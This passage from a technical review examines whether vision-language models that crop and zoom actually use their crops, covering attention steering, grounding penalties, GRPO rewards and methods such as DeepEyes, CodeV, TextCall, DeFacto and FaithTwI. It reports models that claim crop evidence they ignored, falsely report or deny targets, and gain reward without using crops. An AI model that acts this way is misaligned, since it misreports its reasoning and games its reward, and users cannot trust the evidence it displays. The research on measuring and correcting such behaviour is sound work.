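The gains on TextVQA and GQA are evidence that attention can affect answers, and the control shows that the gains depended on which patches the model attended to. In a separate fixed-layer test across four model families, Song and Yoo report much smaller gains of 1.6 points on TextVQA and 2.6 on GQA.

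Steering layer 24's attention this strongly towards random patches of the image lowered accuracy by less than one point on all four benchmarks. If most correct answers had depended on layer 24 attending to the evidence, accuracy should have fallen much further. The evidence may have reached the answer through other layers, or the model may not have needed it. Either way, an attention map of layer 24 would have been a poor guide to what those answers depended on.

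SAGE also fails when its region is wrong. Song and Yoo show an example in which the outside models produced scattered or misplaced regions and the answer stayed wrong. They warn that steering towards such a region can suppress the true evidence, although they don't report how often this happens. SAGE doesn't check whether the region is right, so it has the same weakness as a crop-and-zoom model that relies on its first crop.

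Steering very early layers lowers accuracy far more than steering later ones. When Song and Yoo steered layers 1, 2 and 3 of LLaVA-1.5 together, accuracy on TextVQA fell to 1.1%, while sets of three middle or late layers reached about 62%. Such a large drop only weakly supports the idea that the model relies on those early layers to find evidence, because steering them may simply have disrupted everything that later layers compute.

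As with swapped crops, steering attention to a misleading region would be a stronger test than steering it to a random one. In the office photograph, an experimenter could steer attention to the red mug and see whether the answer changed from "blue" to "red".

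## How training teaches a model to use or ignore its region

Well before models could crop images, researchers tried to train them not to guess answers from the question alone. One early group of methods trained models to rely on regions that people had marked, and accuracy rose. A control experiment then showed that the choice of regions accounted for almost none of the gain.

### Training on marked regions

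In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues re-divided existing VQA data so that the common answers to each type of question differed between the training and test splits. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". If most mugs are white in the training split and blue in the test split, a model that has learned to guess "white" will do badly. They also built GVQA, a model that separates recognising what is in the image from working out what kind of answer the question needs, so that the question's wording has less influence on the answer.

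Two methods from 2019, HINT and self-critical reasoning (SCR), kept an existing model and changed its training. Both use the sensitivity of an answer a to an image region with feature vector v:

S(a, v) = sum of the entries of the gradient of P(a | I, Q) with respect to v

An answer is highly sensitive to a region if a small change in the region's features would change the answer's probability a lot. HINT penalises a model when its sensitivities for the right answer rank the regions differently from human attention maps. SCR penalises it when the right answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or when the region that most influences the right answer influences a wrong one even more. Each method raised the accuracy of UpDn, the attention-based model from 2018, by 8 to 10 percentage points on VQA-CP.

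Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether better grounding explained the gains. They repeated the training with random importance scores and with inverted human scores, which taught the model to be sensitive to the regions people had ignored. UpDn alone scored 40.1% on the VQA-CP v2 test split.

| Regions the training favoured | HINT | SCR |
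|---|---|---|
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the rows were not statistically significant, and any two versions of the same method were both right or both wrong on at least 89% of questions. The model gained just as much with random scores that kept changing, which could not have taught it to look anywhere in particular.

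Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra penalty made the model forget some of its language prior. Accuracy on the training split fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. Forgetting helps on VQA-CP, where guesses based on that prior are wrong. On VQA v2, where common answers stay the same between splits, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test the idea, the team dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushed the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying it to 1% of the training data gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

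Models trained on the marked regions gave relevant regions the most influence more often than the controls did, but they still did so for only 30% of right answers with HINT and 20% with SCR.

The control shows that better grounding did not produce these gains, but it doesn't rule out that better grounding can help. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such methods were trained on poor data about which objects are relevant. In GQA's training data, matching objects to the annotations by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching them by meaning left 2.6. More than half of the objects marked as relevant by position were therefore irrelevant, and a model trained to rely on them would have learned little about grounding.

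### What a reward for right answers leaves out

Most crop-and-zoom models learn by reinforcement learning, often with a method called GRPO. The model attempts the same question several times, and each run receives a reward R. The run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

A = R − mean(R)

Training makes everything the model wrote in a run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

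Suppose a model attempts the question about the mug on the far desk four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An attempt that includes a crop and ends in a right answer gets a bonus of 0.1, like the bonus used for DeepEyes.

| Run | Advantage, answer only | Advantage, with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Crops the far mug and reads "blue" from the crop | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| Crops the red mug and answers "blue" from the photograph | +0.25 | +0.30 |
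| Answers "blue" without cropping | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Answers "red" | −0.75 | −0.80 |

Each reward gives the first two runs equal credit. The bonus favours runs that crop, whether or not the model uses the crop.

Rewarding right answers can still teach a model to use its crops if the questions require them. If the far mug were too small to identify in the full photograph, runs that ignored the crop would usually fail, so runs that used it would earn more reward on average. How much a model learns to use its crops therefore depends on the reward, the training questions and what the model can already do without cropping.

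### DeepEyes during training

To see how training leads a model to ignore its crops, Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training with its released code and 47,000 questions, testing the model every ten steps. The table compares the model at the start of training with the model at the end, 80 steps later. The first two rows show accuracy without the crop tool, and the others show how often the model reported seeing the target after its first crop.

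| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| V\*, no tool | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| HR-Bench 4K, no tool | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| Reports the target when the crop shows it | 75.4% | 100% |
| Reports the target when the crop misses it | 51.7% | 100% |

At the start of training, the model reported the target 24 percentage points more often when it was present than when it was absent. By the end, this gap had closed. Meanwhile, the model became much better at answering from the photograph, so it needed its crops less. The finished model scored 85.5% on V\* with the tool, only 2.2 points more than without it, and on HR-Bench 4K the tool lowered accuracy by two points.

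The two trends fit the account above, but one training run can't show that the first caused the second. The base model was already unreliable, falsely reporting the target in about half of the crops that missed it.

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang and colleagues hypothesise that rewarding only the outcome also explains why so few runs fell into their "calibrated" group. Testing this would require training the same base model on the same questions and changing only the reward. If a model rewarded for right answers stopped responding to its crops, and one with a reward for using them did not, the reward would be the cause. If both stopped, the training questions or the model's starting point would be more likely causes.

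### How much of the improvement needs crops

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a matched comparison of two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with a crop tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which did. They trained both on about 15,000 questions and rewarded only right answers. At each of 21 checkpoints, they measured accuracy on six benchmarks with and without the tool. They then added up the size of the changes in accuracy without the tool over the whole of training, and compared that total with the same total for the tool's advantage.

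Changes in the tool's advantage made up 30% of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL, so over 70% of the learning appeared without any cropping. Qwen3-VL's 22% was a decrease in the tool's advantage, because the model improved faster without the tool than with it.

Training the same models without the tool gave a more convincing result. When tested without crops, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool, while Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%. Practice with crops therefore made almost no difference to how well the models answered from the full image, and ordinary training on the questions is enough to explain their improvement on this test.

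Ma and colleagues also split the cropping tool's effect into help, where access to the tool changes a wrong answer to a right one, and harm, where it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Harm kept falling during training in both models. Help levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL and declined in Qwen3-VL, partly because there were fewer wrong answers left to correct. On questions that a model still could not answer without the tool, cropping became little better at producing the right answer.

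The researchers examined Qwen2.5-VL's most persistent failures by hand. These were questions it got wrong without the tool both before and after training, and still got wrong with it. Among 99 failures that included a crop, the crop was in the wrong place in 52. In another 37, the crop showed enough to answer the question, but the model still answered wrongly. In the last 10, the target was hard to make out even after zooming. Among 100 sampled failures without a crop, the researchers judged that the model should have cropped in 82.

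Cropping sometimes helped in the way it was meant to. Qwen3-VL answered 187 questions correctly only with the crop, and human and AI judges agreed that 93% of these improvements made sense to a person, for instance because the crop showed the target. The share was 63% for Qwen2.5-VL.

Another run added a 0.1 bonus for correct answers that included a crop. Qwen2.5-VL cropped more, which increased both the help and the harm from cropping, while Qwen3-VL changed little. This supports part of the reward account, since rewarding crops mainly led to more cropping. But none of the rewards depended on what a crop showed or whether the model used it, so the experiment did not test whether a reward that did would work better.

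*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two other trained models. Across four families of tasks, it reports little evidence that tools consistently let the models answer questions they could not answer without them.

### Training with the crops removed

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained a model that requests crops but never receives them. Their method, TextCall, replaces every crop with a fixed line of text stating that the image was skipped, in both training and testing. Earlier experiments removed or spoiled crops only after training, so the models faced a situation they had never met. TextCall avoids that mismatch and tests what the crops contribute during training, much as the random regions of 2020 did for human markings.

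The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 worked examples from DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes. The TextCall version averaged 71.2% over six benchmarks, and the version with real crops averaged 69.8%. On V\*, they scored 78.0% and 78.5% respectively, a difference of one question.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the benefit usually credited to the crop comes from the text of the request, which names the target and gives its coordinates. This conclusion is weakened because they do not compare the trained versions with the untrained base model. By their own figures, the base model averages 73.9% on the same six benchmarks when it answers directly with no tool, which is higher than either trained version. If training with crops produced no gain over answering directly, removing the crops could not show where a gain came from. The experiment does show that this training had not taught the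 model to get much from its crops.

They also gave another model, Gemini-3-Flash, different parts of 1,000 training examples. It answered 51.2% of the questions correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the image, and 73.1% without the image but with the text and crop code that preceded the first crop. The text can evidently replace the image here, but the model that wrote it had already processed the image. For example, a request to zoom in on "the blue mug" reveals the answer to a question about the mug's colour.

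When training continued with reinforcement learning, the version with real crops had stopped requesting them by step 300, while TextCall still made requests on about 75% of questions. Shao and colleagues treat the first result as a collapse. For someone relying on the displayed box, however, a direct answer with no box is less misleading than a box the model never looked inside, as is the case for every TextCall box. The experiments used one base model, one set of examples and one random seed, and Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to current benchmarks.

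### Rewarding the right region

The remedies that follow add something to the reward or the training questions. For CodeV, Hou and colleagues score the crops themselves:

R = λ_acc × r_acc + λ_tool × r_tool

Here r_acc scores the answer, r_tool is the average score of the outputs from the model's code, and the two λs are weights. A judge model receives only the question and the output, such as a crop, and rates whether the output offers useful evidence. It is not given the model's code or reasoning because judging those proved unreliable and resource-intensive in early trials. A crop counts as useful even if it shows only one of several relevant objects, but large, uninformative crops score lower.

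Before training CodeV, Hou's team measured how often correct answers on V\* came with at least one crop that showed a target. The share was 57% for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel Reasoner. They report a much higher share for CodeV, with no loss of accuracy.

Yet in the audit by Zhao and colleagues, CodeV described the target as not visible in most of the crops that showed it. The reward helps explain how both findings can be true. For example, two runs might both crop the far desk and answer "blue". In one, the model reads the mug's colour from the crop. In the other, it describes the mug as not visible, crops the desk again and then answers from the photograph. Both runs get the same reward because all the crops show the mug and both answers are right.

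The judge scores a crop without considering what the model writes about it, so the model receives no penalty for a false denial. There is no penalty for taking another crop either, because r_tool is an average. GRPO then gives the same credit to every token in a successful run, including those in the false denial.

This explains why the reward did not correct the habit, but not where the habit came from. It may have come from CodeV's first stage of training, whose worked examples included tasks with several rounds of refinement. A model could have learned from them that a second crop usually follows the first.

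### Declining to answer when the evidence is gone

Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DeFacto*, train a model to notice when it lacks evidence. The model writes one or more boxes, then its reasoning, then its answer. Each training question comes in three forms:

- With the original image, the model should box the evidence and answer.
- With the evidence masked, it should answer "unknown".
- With irrelevant regions masked, it should answer as usual.

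The third form stops the model from answering "unknown" whenever it sees a mask. When the evidence is visible, the answer reward is 1 for a right answer, and "unknown" earns a penalty. When the evidence is masked, "unknown" earns a reward and any other answer earns a penalty. The penalty is largest for the right answer, since the model should have no way of knowing it. A separate reward is higher when the boxes overlap the evidence and lower when they overlap irrelevant regions.

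This assumes the masks are accurate. Software found the evidence for about 100,000 images. If it missed part of the evidence, a model that read the remaining part correctly would receive the largest penalty.

Xu and colleagues tested DeFacto on 1,500 questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence in the image. When that evidence was masked, DeFacto declined to answer 64.1% of the time, compared with 33.1% for DeepEyes. When the whole image was swapped for another, the rates were 61.4% and 40.3%. DeFacto therefore still answered more than a third of the questions in both tests, even though the evidence was missing. The comparison also favours DeFacto, because DeepEyes was not trained to answer "unknown".

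Accuracy rose as the model's boxes overlapped more with the human ones. The overlap score below, mean average precision, also depends on whether the answer is right.

| Training | Overlap score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 0.7 | 52.5% |
| Worked examples, original images only | 0.0 | 53.8% |
| Worked examples, all three forms | 2.9 | 57.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer and format rewards only | 20.9 | 56.8% |
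| All rewards | 35.5 | 60.8% |

The last step added the reward for declining and the reward for choosing good boxes at the same time, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Adding the masked images to the worked examples raised accuracy by 3.2 points before any reinforcement learning, which suggests the images themselves were useful.

Training a model to answer "unknown" when the evidence is missing makes its answer depend on whether the evidence is present, but not necessarily on what the evidence shows. A model could detect a banana, answer "yellow" from its language prior, and answer "unknown" when a mask covers the banana. It would pass this test without using the banana's colour in the image. Replacing the banana with a green one would reveal the problem, because the model would still answer "yellow".

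### Sufficient and minimal crops

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu and colleagues reward crops that contain enough to answer the question and little else. They add one term to the usual rewards for a right answer and a correct format:

R = r_acc + r_format + α × r_s × r_m

The sufficiency reward r_s is the team's 0-or-1 sufficiency score, except that Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaces GPT-4o as the model answering from the crops. The minimality reward r_m is the average number of image tokens in the group's crops divided by the number in the run's own crops. If the average is 400 tokens, a run that uses 200 gets an r_m of 2 and one that uses 800 gets 0.5. Because the formula multiplies r_s by r_m, a small crop gets no reward unless it is sufficient. The weight α lies between 0 and 1.

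Both parts were necessary. Without r_m, the model learned to request very large crops, sometimes of the whole image, which are always sufficient but don't show where the evidence is. With r_m, it learned to request about one tight crop per question.

The crops improved a great deal. GPT-4o judged them sufficient on 75.9% of V\* questions, compared with 41.0% for Pixel Reasoner, the team's main baseline. The effect on the answers was much smaller. Wrong crops lowered V\* accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 for Pixel Reasoner. On the 4K and 8K versions of HR-Bench, the drops were 0.6 and 1.7 points, and neither was statistically significant.

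Sufficiency rose by 35 points, while dependence rose by about two. As with CodeV, the reward is based on whether a good crop exists. Here a different model reads the crop, so the model being trained need not use it.

The same team ran a comparison close to the one that *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* calls for. They trained versions of one starting model with different rewards and tracked the sufficiency of their crops. The new reward gave the best crops. The reward from Pixel Reasoner, which encourages visual operations regardless of what they show, made sufficiency collapse to below the level reached with no cropping reward. This is good evidence that the reward shapes what models crop. The comparison measured only the crops, so it doesn't settle whether the reward determines how much the models' answers depend on them.

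### Training on questions that need the crop

For FaithTwI, Zhao and colleagues left the crops unscored and changed the questions. Software found small objects in large photographs, at most 64 pixels on a side, and a model wrote questions about them. The team dropped any question that the model could answer without the image. Then, at each step of training, they kept a question only if

accuracy with the photograph and the true crop − accuracy with the photograph alone ≥ δ

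where δ is a fixed minimum gain. The current version of the model supplies both accuracies, answering directly without the tool. If it gets the mug question right 25% of the time from the photograph and 75% of the time with the true crop added, the crop is worth 50 points and the question is useful. Once the model can answer from the photograph alone, the question drops out. About 23% of the questions checked passed.

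On a question that passes, a run that ignores a good crop will fail more often than one that uses it. The two no longer get the same average reward, so rewarding right answers can now teach the model to use the crop.

Three other parts of the training support the selection. The model earns a small bonus for answering correctly without a crop when it can already do so reliably, so that its accuracy without crops is a fair measure of what it can do. Some questions have their evidence hidden, and the correct response is that they are unanswerable. Before any reinforcement learning, the model is trained on 1,000 worked examples in which the text describes each crop and states whether the target is visible, including some where the first crop misses the target.

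The table shows how the finished model's 94.5% recognition score and its accuracy changed when the team left parts out.

| Version | False negatives | False positives | Recognition | V\* accuracy | HR-Bench 8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% | 90.1% | 77.3% |
| No bonus for direct answers | 9.8% | 4.9% | 92.6% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| No selection and no bonus | 8.9% | 7.4% | 91.9% | 90.1% | 71.9% |
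| No unanswerable questions | 13.3% | 3.7% | 91.5% | 89.4% | 74.6% |
| No worked examples | 0.0% | 96.3% | 51.9% | 88.0% | 73.3% |

The worked examples improved recognition by far the most. Without them, the model reported the target in nearly every crop, as DeepEyes does, even though it trained on selected questions. With them, it still reached 91.9% when the team removed both the selection and the bonus. That version learned from little more than a reward for right answers, so such a reward doesn't necessarily destroy a model's ability to read its crops.

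This only partly supports Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis that unfaithful cropping comes from training questions that don't need a crop. Selection was neither necessary nor sufficient for good recognition. A fairer test would use easy questions throughout, but when the team trained on the DeepEyes questions instead of their own, the model had almost stopped cropping by step 13, leaving too few crops to check. The results also don't show whether reinforcement learning improved recognition or merely preserved what the worked examples had taught, because the team reports no score for the model between the two stages.

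Selection mattered more for accuracy on the largest images. Adding it raised accuracy on HR-Bench 8K from 71.9% to 74.8%, and adding the bonus as well raised it to 77.3%. Selection gave a smaller gain without worked examples or without the bonus.

The finished model also gained more from cropping than DeepEyes does. On HR-Bench 8K, it scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it, and a version that trained and answered without crops scored 70.6%. The tool added only one point for the replicated DeepEyes on that benchmark. The TextCall result therefore may not apply to all training, because returned crops can help when the questions require them.

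A model can recognise a crop without depending on it for its answer, and the published tests of FaithTwI don't include replacing its crops and counting how many final answers change.

### Where accuracy and faithfulness part ways

Accuracy and faithful reading rose together in the full version of FaithTwI. In DeFacto, accuracy rose, the boxes improved, and the model refused more often when evidence was missing. In the replication of DeepEyes, accuracy also rose, but the model lost its ability to tell a good crop from a bad one.

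V\* accuracy barely indicates which of these has happened. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, DeepEyes, CodeV and Pixel Reasoner score within 1.3 points of each other on V\* (85.6%, 84.8% and 84.3%), but their recognition scores range from 50% to 71%. The version of FaithTwI without worked examples beats all three on V\* but recognises targets at about chance level. Liu and colleagues likewise found no consistent relationship between their faithfulness scores and accuracy across models.

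Some benchmarks designed to catch false claims are more revealing. On HaloQuest, which tests whether models describe things that aren't there, the full FaithTwI scored 70.7% and the version without worked examples scored 34.2%. On RePOPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is in a photograph, both versions scored 93.6%. CodeV came second to FaithTwI among the released models on HaloQuest, with 62.2%, even though it answered that most targets were absent from its crops. That tendency may help on a test where the correct response is often that something is missing.
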